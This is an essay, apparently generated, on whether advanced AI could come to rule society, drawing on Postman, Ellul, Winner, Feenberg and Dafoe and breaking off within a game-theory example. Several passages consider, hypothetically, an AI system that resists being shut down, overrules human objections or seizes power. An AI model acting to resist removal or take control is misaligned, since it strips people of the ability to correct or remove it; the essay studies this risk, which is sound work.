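# Would Advanced AI Rule Society? Technopoly, Rule by AI, and How People Could Prepare

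## What it means for technology to rule a society

In his 1992 book Technopoly, the American critic Neil Postman used that word for a society that seeks its authority and satisfactions in technology and takes its orders from it. He was writing about things like opinion polls and office computers, which don't command people the way a king or a parliament does. Artificial intelligence (AI) has since raised the question of whether machines could come to govern people outright. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's Superintelligence Labs, published an essay against what he called a "handover" to AI. According to the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal, he finds it hard to imagine people keeping control over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are in every field.

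A handover, though, can range from a ministry letting software sort its mail to a country losing the ability to switch off the program that runs its courts. Telling such cases apart requires a few distinctions, most of which long predate computers.

### Influence, power, authority and legitimacy

Influence is any effect on what people think or do. A weather forecast influences millions of people every morning without obliging them to do anything. Power is the ability to make people do things whether they want to or not. A blackmailer has it, and so does the owner of the only bridge into town. Authority is a recognized right to decide. When a referee awards a penalty, the players line up for it even if they think the call was wrong, because they accept that the decision belongs to the referee.

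The philosopher Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, describes legitimacy as the property that public decision-making needs to exercise coercive authority over people rightfully. A junta can hold effective authority for decades without legitimacy. Philosophers disagree about where legitimacy comes from, but that argument can wait, since whether something rules is a separate matter from whether it ought to.

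An AI system can have influence, authority or power without having the others. A chatbot that millions of voters consult before an election has a lot of influence but no authority. A program that can cut off a city's electricity has power over the residents, even if none of them accepts its right to use that power.

### Two senses of rule

In the general sense, technology rules a society when it shapes the society's aims, standards and choices, even though no machine issues commands. In the much narrower sense of direct rule, an AI system makes binding decisions for a society, and people cannot in practice overrule or remove it.

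Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system of governance in which algorithms gather and organise the data behind decisions, and in doing so structure and constrain how people act within it. He allows that computers may one day seize control of government bodies and use them for their own ends, but he is writing about something more mundane that already exists. He builds on the sociologist Aneesh, who compared algocracy with the older arrangements of markets, where prices structure what people do, and bureaucracies, where laws and regulations do. Prices shape people's behaviour without being a government, and algorithms can too.

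The "chaotic storage" system in some of Amazon's warehouses, one of Danaher's examples, is a clear case of rule in the general sense but not of direct rule. Software gives each incoming item a barcode and assigns it to any free shelf space, which puts unrelated products side by side. No person can keep track of where everything is, so workers filling orders have to follow routes that the software plots. Work in the warehouse depends almost totally on an algorithm, but Amazon's managers chose the system for its efficiency and could go back to sorting by product type if they were willing to pay for it.

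The general sense is also broad enough to include clocks and roads. Someone who shows that technology shapes what a society wants therefore needs a further argument to show that machines will give that society orders.

Three tests pick out direct rule:

1. Who has the last word? If the system decides one way and a responsible person decides the other, only one of those decisions can stand.
2. Do people obey? A decision that officials ignore and citizens evade is only an opinion.
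3. Can people remove the decider? They might switch it off, replace it or take away its mandate, but the cost has to be one that they could actually bear.

An AI system rules directly when it has the last word, people carry out what it decides, and they have no workable way to get rid of it. All three conditions depend on what happens in practice, and formal rules can make a system's power look larger or smaller than it is. In the United Kingdom, no bill becomes law without the monarch's assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708, so someone who read only the constitutional rules would wrongly conclude that the monarch has the last word. An official with a formal right to overrule a computer may likewise not have the last word in practice.

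Whether an institution or machine rules a society depends heavily on whether people can remove it or change its powers. Many human institutions make final decisions in their own field and are obeyed. An independent central bank, for example, sets interest rates that the government of the day cannot reverse, and the whole economy adjusts. It does not rule the country, partly because its field is narrow and partly because a legislature can rewrite its statute. Similarly, a traffic light makes binding decisions that most drivers follow without thinking, but its scope is narrow and the council can remove it. Direct rule over a society would have to extend to matters that bind everyone, such as law, taxation and the use of force.

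### In, on and out of the loop

People who write about automated decisions often classify them by the human's role. Danaher takes the terms from the debate over military drones. With a human in the loop, a robotic weapon selects targets and uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can do both by itself while a person watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without human oversight or override. The same labels apply to software that grants loans or selects people for inspection.

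These labels are useful, but they cover less than the three tests do. A person can be in the loop and still contribute very little. Danaher distinguishes systems whose reasons people can put into words from systems that rely on factors too complex for anyone to understand, and notes that people supervising the second kind may be badly equipped to second-guess them. The labels also describe a single decision and leave out the arrangement around it. A minister might be able to shut down a system in an afternoon even if no human takes part in its individual decisions.

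### A tax authority, step by step

Tax enforcement is Danaher's example too, and it is realistic. Revenue agencies are often short of staff, and software can find connections between separate sets of financial data that their officials miss. Suppose an authority receives ten million returns a year and has enough staff to audit 20,000 of them.

At first the tax agency buys software that only groups returns by size and type and flags missing pages. Inspectors make the final decision about whom to audit, and the program gives them no instructions to obey. Without it, the work would take somewhat longer and the agency would pay some overtime. But the program already has influence, because with ten million returns in the queue, the order in which files come up largely determines which ones anyone opens.

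Next the software recommends. It scores every return for risk and lists 20,000 names, and an inspector must sign each one before a letter goes out. In the terms of the weapons debate, this is a human in the loop, since nothing happens without a command. (Danaher would say "on the loop" if the program runs unprompted, which suggests that the labels shouldn't be relied on too heavily.) Who has the last word now depends on whether the signature reflects a real decision. An inspector with half an hour per file and a readable list of reasons really does decide, while one with forty seconds and a bare number probably doesn't. Looking at the disagreements, and at what happens to an inspector who keeps saying no, is more telling than counting refusals, because good software would give inspectors few grounds to refuse. People who obey the letter are still obeying the inspector, whose signature gives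 it force. The software remains easy to remove while the staff still know how to pick cases themselves.

Then the authority lets the software order audits, subject to override. Letters go out automatically, and an inspector has thirty days to cancel. This is a human on the loop. The change from recommending matters because an audit now goes ahead if the inspector does nothing. Fifty inspectors would have four hundred letters each to review, and the software's selections would stand in any cases they didn't reach. Taxpayers and their banks comply whether a person or the software picked the name, since a letter from the tax authority has the force of law. The authority can still switch the program off, but it may have stopped training people to choose whom to audit.

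Finally the authority drops the override, which takes the human out of the loop. The software's decisions are now final within the authority, and people obey them. But if a taxpayer can appeal to a judge who can quash the audit, the judge makes the final decision in the country. If the law rules out such appeals, the software's decisions are final in the country too. The software still does not rule directly, because the legislature can repeal the law and the ministry can end the contract. The state has delegated the decision to the software but kept the right to take it back.

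That right could become useless in practice. The state might have nobody left who can do the work, and it might run out of money for its police within weeks of shutting the system down. Or the system might be able to resist being shut down, which ordinary audit software can't do. Either way, the system would pass all three tests, but only for tax audits.

### AGI, superintelligence and AI in late 2026

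The tax example doesn't require advanced AI. A crude scoring formula could end up determining the final decision, while a highly capable system that only answers questions might have no authority at all. Capability still matters because it affects how much control people have reason to hand over and how hard it would be for them to take it back.

Most of the argument is about two levels of AI capability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do about the full range of human intellectual work as well as people do. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), or simply superintelligence, is a system far better than the best humans in practically every intellectual field. Neither definition is generally agreed on. Some people compare AGI with a typical adult, and others with an expert in each profession. They also disagree about whether physical work counts and how reliable the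 system has to be. Wang's thousandfold superintelligence illustrates the idea, but there is no agreed unit for measuring it.

In December 2026, the clearest evidence of what AI systems could do came from mathematics. Hundreds of long-open problems had been solved since September, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI model. Earlier in the year Anthropic had reported that Claude could not resolve the problem. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean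 verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Several independent checking programs had accepted it, and two comparison tools had confirmed that it proved the Riemann Hypothesis itself and not a similar-looking statement.

Official recognition is slower. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which has offered $1 million for a solution since 2000, requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). In December, the International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) noted that no journal had yet published a complete version of the proof that people can read. The institute's president said "We haven't decided" about the prize, as quoted on 4 December in Forshaw's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis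 mean for mathematics?* (2026).

Nobody, including Alpöge, yet understands the whole proof. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) object to this in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, because they think a proof has to give people insight. Mathematicians who accept the theorem anyway are treating the checking software as an authority, since they accept its result without having followed the argument. This authority is mild, because anyone who doubts the result can rerun the checks or write another checker, and people will still decide who gets the prize.

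How far this ability extends beyond mathematics is much less clear. Wang, whose company is competing to build advanced AI, thinks the scientific problems of capability are probably solved. He calls coding nearly solved and says other fields still need specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. That possibility deserves some weight, because a machine can check a proof exactly and at once, and very little other work can be checked that way. The Riemann proof is strong evidence that an AI system can outdo the best specialists in one field. Showing that AI had reached AGI, as defined above, would take the same sort of evidence from management, law, teaching and many other kinds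 of work.

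## The view that technology already governs: Postman, Ellul and Winner

Long before machines could prove hard theorems, several writers had concluded that technology was governing modern societies. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul (1954), in *The Technological Society*, argued that efficient methods were spreading into every part of life and that nobody was directing them. The American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, tried to explain how people lose control of systems they built. Postman (1992) drew on this tradition and called the result "technopoly."

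Postman, Ellul and Winner all meant rule in the general sense. They thought technology had come to set society's aims, even though people still held every office and gave every order. If they were right, AGI could at most take over control that people had already largely lost.

### Three kinds of culture

Postman sorts cultures into tool-using cultures, technocracies and technopolies. *What Neil Postman has to say* (Kaplan, 1995) reprints the passages where Postman defines them.

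In a tool-using culture, people invent tools to solve pressing physical problems, as with the watermill and the heavy plough, or to serve their religion, art and politics, as with the cathedral. Postman thinks all cultures were tool-using until the seventeenth century. Their tools could be quite sophisticated, but people's beliefs limited how they used them. The chapter notes *From Tools to Technocracy in Technopoly* list Pope Innocent II's condemnation of the crossbow in the twelfth century as one of his examples. It isn't a great example, since European armies went on using crossbows for centuries.

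In a technocracy, tools become central to how people think, and custom, religion and politics have to adjust to them. The telescope contributed to this shift by undermining the belief that the Earth stood at the centre of creation. Francis Bacon contributed by arguing in the early 1600s that people should seek knowledge to improve their lives. But the older beliefs survived, and Postman finds the two outlooks in tension in nineteenth-century America, in the writings of Thoreau, Mark Twain and Tocqueville.

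A technocracy becomes a technopoly when people lose sight of the older outlook, even though nobody has banned it. Postman writes that technopoly makes the alternatives "invisible and therefore irrelevant", and he thinks this happens through changes in what words mean. People still talk about truth, family, politics and intelligence, but they come to use these words for things that technology can deliver. For example, a head teacher might sincerely say that she wants educated pupils but mean pupils with high test scores. Postman dates the shift to technopoly to the early twentieth century and links it to Frederick Winslow Taylor, the engineer who timed factory workers with a stopwatch and taught that calculation should replace their judgement.

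Postman calls the result "totalitarian technocracy", comparing it to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where nobody needs to forbid the old ways of living because hardly anyone can imagine wanting them. He therefore applies the term even to a country where anyone can still go to church, although it sounds overblown there.

### Too much information, and the machinery for managing it

Postman also defines technopoly as what happens when a society's defences against information break down. These defences are institutions that let people ignore some information. A court, for example, excludes certain kinds of evidence, and a school curriculum leaves out nearly everything a teacher could teach.

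The breakdown works as a loop. Technology increases the supply of information, which strains the existing means of controlling it. People then add new controls, but if those are also technical, they produce still more information and worsen the strain. In the end, according to the passages in Kaplan, people can't find meaning in what happens to them and have trouble imagining a reasonable future.

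Hiring shows how AI could fit this pattern. Suppose an employer gets 200 applications for a job and reads them all. Applicants then start using chatbots to write their letters, and the employer gets 5,000. She buys software to rank them. Applicants learn what the software ranks highly, tailor their letters to it, and send even more. Each side has acted sensibly, but the employer now knows less about each applicant than she did at the start.

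Still, Postman's loop is a tendency at best. A good spam filter is a technical means of control, and it leaves its owner with less to read. Postman would need to show that senders respond by sending so much more that the owner ends up worse off, which doesn't always happen.

The institutions that used to filter information also lose influence to technical substitutes. One substitute is bureaucracy, whose forms simplify a complicated life by leaving out whatever doesn't fit in their boxes. Another is expertise. According to *Automated technology alters our behavior*, a set of university notes on the chapter, people turn to technicians to settle disputes that they would once have taken to clergy or lawyers. Statistics also simplify. An IQ test reduces a long argument about what intelligence is to a number, and an opinion poll reduces a half-formed view to a yes or a no.

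Postman calls techniques such as IQ tests and polls invisible technologies. They have no wires or moving parts, so people don't think of them as technology and rarely ask whether to adopt them. They also show that rule in the general sense doesn't depend on clever machines.

Postman's longest example is medicine. Doctors once depended heavily on what patients told them. The stethoscope, invented in France in 1816, let a doctor listen to the chest directly, and Postman thinks it introduced the ideas that medicine is about the disease and not the person, and that an instrument is more trustworthy than a patient. With X-rays and laboratory tests, doctors relied even less on patients' accounts, until they could settle a case from the results with hardly any conversation. He complains about American doctors who order tests instead of using their judgement, and about illnesses caused by treatment.

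There are two problems with this. First, high blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so doctors usually can't detect it from what a patient says, but they can with a cuff. Much of the authority of instruments comes from their accuracy, and Postman's complaint is strongest where doctors rely on a reading and neglect something they still need to know, such as how much pain the patient is in. Second, according to SuperSummary's *Technopoly*, Postman himself argues that the United States was more predisposed than Britain to accept medical technology. But if two countries with access to the same instruments practise medicine differently, the instruments alone didn't determine how they practise it.

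Postman thinks the computer suits a technopoly better than any other technology, partly because it lets people avoid responsibility for decisions. A clerk who says "the computer has determined" that a claim fails ends the conversation without taking the blame. Postman compares the phrase to saying that something is God's will. This works as long as nobody at the counter may question the output and nobody behind the counter remembers the reason for the rule. The tax inspector with forty seconds per file is in the same position. This is among the easiest of Postman's claims to check, since an investigator can pick a wrong decision and ask who answers for it.

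### Why the efficient method wins

Postman describes people's surrender to technology but is less clear about why it happens, which Ellul tries to explain. Ellul's central term is "technique", which the sociologist Robert Merton defines in his foreword to *The Technological Society* as any complex of standardized means for getting a predetermined result. Technique includes assembly lines, filing systems, propaganda campaigns and training programmes for jet pilots, and machines are only a small part of it. *The Sociology of Technique*, a chapter of a later book on Ellul, similarly describes technique as a rational method for reaching an organization's goals as efficiently as current technology and social organization allow.

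Ellul gives technique several features, and three of them carry most of his argument.

The choice of method is automatic. Once someone has measured two methods and found that one gets better results, there is nothing left to decide, just as nobody decides that 4 is greater than 3. A person who picks the more efficient method is only "a device for recording effects", and Ellul adds that a machine could do the same job. The efficient method also drives out whatever isn't technical. He thinks that a government facing skilled propaganda can't answer it with culture or religion and has to produce propaganda of its own. A group may keep its traditional methods, but then it competes with people who don't, and it loses. (The political scientist Allan Dafoe later built a fuller account around this kind of competition.)

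Technique also drives its own growth, which Ellul calls self-augmentation. His two laws are that technical progress within a given civilization is irreversible and that it tends to grow geometrically. It grows partly because technical solutions create technical problems. For example, kitchen disposal units let people wash their garbage down the sink, the garbage pollutes the rivers, and engineers then have to find ways to put oxygen back into the water.

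Techniques also combine. Ten techniques make 45 possible pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the number of techniques roughly quadruples the number of pairs. That is fast, but slower than geometric growth, which multiplies by a fixed factor at each step. If combinations can be any size, their number does grow geometrically, because each new technique doubles it. But most of those combinations are useless, and somebody has to find the useful ones. Ellul notes that the number of scientists and technicians had doubled every decade for a century and a half. If a million scientists kept doubling at that rate, there would be about eight billion of them after 130 years. So his second law holds only as long as there are enough people to do the work, unless something other than people can do it.

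Finally, Ellul argues that technique is autonomous, meaning that politics, economics and morality no longer steer it, although physical laws still limit it. Engineers judge technical problems by technical standards and treat moral objections as irrelevant. In his account, people are still needed for now, but they are mainly a source of mistakes. He cites a figure that ten per cent of telephone calls go to wrong numbers because of human error, and comments drily on the use people make of "so perfect an apparatus".

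Merton sums this up by saying that nobody wills or arranges it. Ellul is describing what happens when a great many people each pick the better method, not a conspiracy of engineers.

Ellul's argument is weakest in its use of the word "efficient". Efficiency is output per unit of input, and someone has to decide what counts as output. A factory loaf may provide the most bread per penny but be a poor choice for anyone who cares about taste. So measurement can identify the best method only after people have decided what they want. Ellul's answer is that they have stopped discussing what they want. His argument depends heavily on that claim, and Winner makes a better case for it than he does.

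### Ends that change to fit the means

Winner thinks that large modern systems seldom fit the way people usually think about tools, in which they have an aim, choose a tool that serves it, use the tool, and judge the result against the aim. Hardly anyone follows such a system from purpose to result. Most people meet it only as consumers of what it produces or as workers somewhere in the middle of the process.

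Under these conditions, Winner sees a process he calls reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means." In its simplest form, a general wish becomes a wish for a particular product. Someone who wants to get around comes to want a car, and therefore roads, fuel and repair shops. Winner remarks that he votes for his electricity company's whole network every time he switches on his typewriter.

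Measurement can change aims too. Winner's example is the American college entrance examination. A computer could score only pencil marks in boxes, so the test left out writing. Students spent much of their final school years practising for the test, and teachers told the testing organization that schools wouldn't value writing unless the test required it. Teaching shifted toward what the machines could score, although nobody had decided that writing was unimportant.

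Ellul takes an odder case from the historian Sigfried Giedion. Early attempts to mechanize bread-making went badly because living dough didn't behave as the machines required. Manufacturers tried changing the bread, and mechanization succeeded when customers' tastes changed too.

At the largest scale, reverse adaptation involves power in a more familiar form. In outline, Winner argues that the parts of a large system depend on one another, so trouble in one can stop the rest. Managers respond by planning, and because their plans depend on controlling suppliers, customers and regulators, they extend that control. Drawing on the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, Winner lists ways in which big firms escape market discipline: they buy up their suppliers, use their size to set prices, and sign long contracts. They also lobby over the laws meant to restrain them. By then the system's original purpose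 may have become a nuisance to the people running it. Since the public can upset their plans by changing that purpose, they do better to shape what the public wants.

The philosopher Herbert Marcuse had reached a similar conclusion in a different way. In a 1941 article, and then in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), he argued that technology changes what people regard as rational. Once an efficient system makes their lives comfortable, objecting to it looks unreasonable, and they acquire needs that only the system can satisfy. His "technological rationality" explains why people might happily go along with reverse adaptation. It also commits him to the awkward claim that some of contented people's wants aren't really their own.

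### A ruler, or a habit of mind?

Nothing that Postman, Ellul or Winner describes passes the three tests for direct rule. Technique can't overrule a minister, because it produces no decisions for the minister to disagree with. People don't obey it the way they obey a court. It also has no off switch, because it isn't a single thing.

Winner accepts much of this. He says his argument is that the relation between the car and its driver has gone wrong, not that "the car literally drives itself". According to the essay *Reframing Technocracy*, he wants to replace the question "Who governs?" with "What governs?" He is asking whether certain conditions and requirements decide how a technological society operates, whoever holds office.

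The question is a good one, but "governs" here means something closer to "constrains" than "rules". Switzerland's mountains govern the country in this sense, since they constrain every Swiss government, but nobody would say that they rule it. Postman, Ellul and Winner would probably reply that technology, unlike mountains, changes what people want, and that something that shapes both people's options and their wishes has a deeper hold on them than any king. *From Essentialism to Constructivism* classes theories like Ellul's as "substantive" because they treat tools as more than neutral instruments and hold that how people do things determines who they are.

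That reply makes technology very important without making it a ruler. Ellul often writes as though technique had aims of its own, such as advancing and eliminating rivals. Read literally, those sentences describe an agent that doesn't exist, so it is safer to restate them in terms of what people do. "Technique eliminates the individual" can mean that managers remove people from a process because people make mistakes. This wording is less frightening, and it makes clear that the managers could have chosen otherwise.

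Postman, Ellul and Winner describe more than attitudes. Postman's version comes closest to describing a habit of mind, and he says himself that technopoly is "also a state of mind". But a habit of mind is hard to shake off when a budget and an exam system support it. A parent may think the college entrance test is foolish, but their child still has to take it.

### What could count against it

Ellul's claims are hard to test against evidence. He says that technical progress is irreversible, but he applies this law to technique as a whole and not to any particular technique, so it isn't refuted by airlines ending supersonic passenger flights in 2003 after decades of service. When factory owners break up a large plant that had been working well, he says that they have found it less efficient from another point of view. If any standard people might choose by counts as a kind of efficiency, then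 every choice confirms that people choose efficiency. He also accounts for protest, arguing that rebellious books and movements let people enjoy the feeling of revolt and so keep them from actually revolting.

We learn little about the world from a theory that can absorb its opponents this easily. Ellul's 1964 foreword is more modest than the chapters that follow it. He calls his forecast a probability that events could prove false, and he names three things that would upset it: a general war, God's intervention, or enough people becoming aware of the danger and asserting their freedom. He also denies that people used to be free, saying that taboo and ritual once determined their lives and technique does so now. But the exception for people asserting their freedom is a large one, since it would mean that technique was autonomous only because people hadn't tried to change course.

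One of Ellul's claims can be tested against evidence. He describes the difference between democracy, Communism and Fascism as superficial, because all of them depend on the same techniques. North and South Korea make a fair test, since they began as one country with one culture and had much the same technology available in 1945. Few people who have lived in both would call the difference superficial. Ellul could correctly point out that both states have planners, mass production and modern police, but that similarity leaves out most of what people care about in a government.

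Winner's account can be tested more easily, because he asks whether it would matter if different people, with different beliefs, took charge of a system. If the system carries on as before under new owners or a new government with other aims, its own requirements were doing much of the governing, whereas a change in its behaviour suggests that people were in control. A small example is the college entrance test, to which the College Board added a compulsory essay in 2005, before making it optional in 2016 and dropping it in 2021. People could change the test to suit the aim once they had noticed the problem, but they later gave up on the change, which lends some support to Winner's suspicion that a mass test tends towards whatever is cheap to score.

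Other critics have raised similar objections to Postman. Alexander Star, reviewing the book in *The New Republic*, thought it neglected how people actually develop, adapt and regulate technology. Russell Neuman argued that ordinary people are fairly good at skimming and filtering information and don't feel swamped by it. When Postman says there are no great "computerers" as there are great writers or painters, Kaplan replies impatiently that there are no great "pencilers" either. The reply is glib but fair, because Postman compared a tool with an art when he should have compared it with another tool.

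His claim that computers are useless against the most serious problems has also aged badly. He says that hunger, crime and broken families don't come from a lack of information. That's true of some famines, where everyone knew and nobody with power cared. But health officials who learn of an outbreak two weeks late do lack information, and people die as a result. A narrower claim holds up much better, namely that people who own a powerful tool tend to see the kinds of problems it can solve.

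I think that narrower version and reverse adaptation are the parts of the tradition worth keeping, and neither depends on technology being autonomous. In *The Whale and the Reactor*, Winner went on to ask how people could limit technology to fit the kind of world they would like to build, which suggests he thought they still had some control over it. Postman also looked for a remedy, in schools.

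### What AGI would change

Girdham remarks in *Neil Postman's 'Technopoly'* that Postman's name now comes up often in arguments about AI. The computer scientist Cal Newport used Postman's term "technopoly" in a 2023 essay for *The New Yorker*, arguing that people can leave a technopoly by trying out new tools and dropping the ones that do more harm than good. Paul Kingsnorth's *Against the Machine* (2025) is much gloomier. Kingsnorth draws on the older critics of technology and treats AI as the latest stage of a very long process in which what he calls the Machine replaces religion, place and inherited ways of living. He gives readers reasons to withdraw as far as they can, whereas Newport gives them a policy to argue for.

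There is a good case that AGI would complete what Postman, Ellul and Winner described. Ellul expected machines with an "electronic brain" to surpass human intellectual power, and he thought technicians would remove people from one process after another because people are unpredictable. An AGI that did the work of managers and officials would fit that forecast closely. Reverse adaptation would also occur with AI. A ministry that runs its schools through an AI system will probably come to want what the system can measure, even if the system is completely obedient.

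Parts of the older picture don't apply to today's AI. Postman thought of the computer as a device for moving information around, "mostly in calculating mode", and he contrasted calculation with conversation about what matters. He did allow that computers might one day enrich writing as books had done. People now talk about what matters with chatbots. This may or may not be good for them, but a critic can't dismiss an AI system as mere arithmetic when it can discuss the purpose of a school with a head teacher.

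The larger difference is that Ellul's system depends on people, while one run by advanced AI might not. Ellul says that human beings "are, indeed, always necessary" to technical progress, even if almost anyone with the right training will do. People can therefore resist the system. Workers can strike, clerks can stall paperwork, and a new generation can want something different. If AI systems could do the research, run the factories and staff the ministries, those ways of resisting would lose much of their force. The shortage of scientists that limits Ellul's second law would also disappear.

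AGI could also be capable of ruling, unlike anything Postman, Ellul and Winner found. Technique has no plans, but an AGI might have them, or might act in ways that are hard to tell apart from having them. It could issue a decision, hear an objection and overrule it. In its capacity for direct rule, then, AGI would differ in kind from earlier technology. Direct rule is also separate from technopoly, because a thoroughly technopolist society could still be able to switch off every machine it owns, and a machine could seize power by force in a society with no trace of technopoly.

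The two are connected mainly through habit. Officials who have spent twenty years telling people that the computer has decided will find it easy to let a better computer decide more, and they may not notice when they can no longer take a decision back. In one respect, AGI would be easier to deal with than technique, which involves a culture's whole way of thinking. An AI system runs on particular computers operated by some company or government, so people who want to keep control of it at least know where to start looking.

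## The view that societies govern their technology, AI included

Many of the sociologists and historians who came after Postman, Ellul and Winner studied technology more closely and reached the opposite conclusion. These scholars, the social constructivists, think that people make technology what it is. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, said in a February 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours that when they traced how an invention had come about, they found people with ideas and interests making decisions, and no "machine". On their view, whether AI ends up ruling anyone depends on what people build, buy and tolerate.

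### How the bicycle got its shape

The best-known constructivist case is the early bicycle, which the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker described in 1984. In the 1870s the leading design in England was the high-wheeler, or penny-farthing, whose rider sat above a front wheel about a metre and a half across. Nobody at the time was trying to build a modern bicycle, though the high-wheeler now looks like a clumsy first attempt at one. Athletic young men liked it, partly because it was dangerous and they could show off on it. Women in long skirts could hardly ride it, and older men saw it as a machine that threw people over the handlebars. Pinch and Bijker use the term "interpretive flexibility" for the way groups with different problems understood the same machine differently. As a result, these groups had no shared idea of what would count as a better one.

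Makers spent years trying tricycles, smaller wheels and other arrangements before the low "safety bicycle", with a chain to the back wheel, became the standard design in the 1890s. The air-filled tyre, which John Dunlop introduced in 1888 to reduce vibration, indirectly helped it succeed. Racing cyclists didn't think of vibration as a problem and found the fat tyres funny, but when riders who used them started winning, the racers wanted them too, for speed. Pinch and Bijker call the end of such a dispute closure, after which everybody takes the design for granted and forgets that people ever argued about it.

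This is a problem for Ellul, who thought that measurement leaves nothing to choose, because a racer and a nervous beginner can agree on every measurement of two bicycles and still want different ones. But engineering mattered too. The pedals of a high-wheeler turned the front wheel directly, so each turn carried the rider one wheel circumference, or about 4.7 metres. A chain that turns the back wheel twice for each turn of the pedals covers the same distance with a wheel half the size. Once makers could produce good chains, no rider, not even an athletic young man, had to sit so high to go fast. Social groups affected how long the high-wheeler lasted and who could ride what in the meantime, but it's hard to believe that different groups would have kept it as the standard bicycle permanently.

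### Feenberg's case for democratic design

When several designs would work, something other than engineering must determine which one a society adopts. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg thinks the interests of whoever is in charge usually determine the choice, and that these interests become hard to see once they are turned into technical standards, which he calls technical codes. An engineer who follows a technical code is doing sound work and may never learn that people once fought over it.

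One of his examples is the steamboat boiler. Explosions on American rivers killed or injured more than 5,000 people between 1816, when regulation was first proposed, and 1852, when Congress passed a law with strong enforcement powers. Builders could have made boilers safer all along, but that cost money and passengers kept buying tickets. After the law, safety became part of what people meant by a boiler, and shipping companies today don't calculate what they could save by using less safe ones.

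Feenberg concludes that people should have a say in the designs they live with, because those designs bind them much as laws do. They can get that say through regulation and lawsuits, or by using a system in ways its designers didn't intend. In the 1980s the French state telephone company gave households a terminal called Minitel for looking up information, and users turned it largely into a way of sending each other messages. Similarly, whoever designed the software for tax audits chose whether an audit goes ahead when an inspector does nothing, and a legislature could require the opposite.

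People are unlikely to demand a say if they think there is nothing to decide. Dotson (2015) notes that scholars have long recognized an antidemocratic slant in technological determinism. He thinks the constraints people live with every day help lead them to see particular technologies as obligatory. Someone who has never managed to refuse a technology will reasonably doubt that refusing is possible. According to Dafoe, some critics of AI companies similarly complain that talking about AGI as something that is simply coming takes away people's chance to imagine AI differently.

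The boiler law took 36 years, which may be too slow for a technology that moves quickly. It also had the advantage that one government had authority over every steamboat owner on the river, so no owner who bought a safe boiler lost business to a rival with a cheap one. Where no single authority governs all the rivals, wanting a better design may not be enough to get it adopted.

### What determinists claim, and at what scale

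Dafoe's 2015 article *On Technological Determinism* centres on that problem. He had started his doctorate in a Cornell department known for constructivist work, hoping to explain long-run trends in technology, and his teachers told him that technological determinism was a straw man nobody seriously held. In the article he treats it as a family of quite different claims that technology develops to some extent by its own logic and shapes society.

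The mildest claim, called technological politics, is that people pursue political aims through design. Paris's straight boulevards, for example, made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. A constructivist can accept this, because people are still using the technology to get what they want. Technological momentum is the idea that a system becomes harder to change as people spend money on it and form habits around it. American cities that spread out for the car are now hard to serve with other kinds of transport. A further claim, which Dafoe takes from Winner, is that people invent one thing after another without foreseeing the results, so history follows neither their choices nor a fixed path.

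The strongest claims concern trends that seem to continue whatever anyone wants. The number of transistors on a chip rose so steadily for decades that engineers could predict it years ahead. Germany and Japan were back on their pre-war growth paths within about a decade of the Second World War. Dafoe also gives an example from AI, where researchers had the basic ideas for training neural networks long before they were much use, because computing cost too much. Once it became cheap, any doctoral student could experiment, so somebody was bound to find out how well the ideas worked. He suspects that many stories about how technology could have developed differently, such as the electric car winning early on, exaggerate how open the choice was.

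These claims call for different responses. People who dislike the politics of a design can argue with its designer, while those concerned about a technology's momentum have reason to act before the money is spent. Neither response does much about a trend that continues no matter who is involved.

Dafoe attributes the long quarrel between determinists and constructivists to the different scales they study. Scholars who read the letters and minutes behind one invention nearly always conclude that individuals and ideas mattered. Those who compare civilizations over centuries tend to find patterns that no individual chose. He compares them to scientists studying waves. One group shows that wind makes ripples, another shows that thrown rocks do, and both laugh at a colleague who thinks that water levels follow the Moon. The colleague is right about the tides but can't explain how the Moon causes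 them. Both sides can therefore be right, but determinists still need to explain how the patterns they find arise.

Dafoe's own explanation is military-economic adaptationism. Constructivists often say that technology only opens a door, and Dafoe replies that "it's military economic competition that forces us through." A group can live however it likes in the short run, but it needs resources to keep going and has to survive its neighbours. If one group adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger, the others come under pressure to follow, and may lose their resources to it if they don't. Over time, competition removes the arrangements that can't keep up, even if people preferred them.

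He takes an example from the historian Thomas Hughes. Britain once had many small local power systems, which suited its preference for local government, but it replaced them with a national grid when they became too costly to keep. In the interview he dates the change to the Second World War, but in 1926 Parliament had already set up the body that built the grid, so ordinary economic pressure was driving much of the change before the war.

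The mechanism is plausible but harder to test than it looks. Because wars are rare, most of the pressure must come through leaders who anticipate a threat and adapt early. But Dafoe more or less admits that a leader who modernizes the army out of fear behaves much like one who does it for national glory. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, warns that military historians can slip into determinist explanations without noticing. Dafoe also accepts that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, which should give societies today more choice than earlier ones had.

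### Two rivals and a penalty

A small game shows how people who all dislike an outcome can still bring it about. Suppose two rival states, A and B, are each deciding whether to hand military planning over to AI. Both would prefer that neither did. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B abstains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A abstains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A adopts** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

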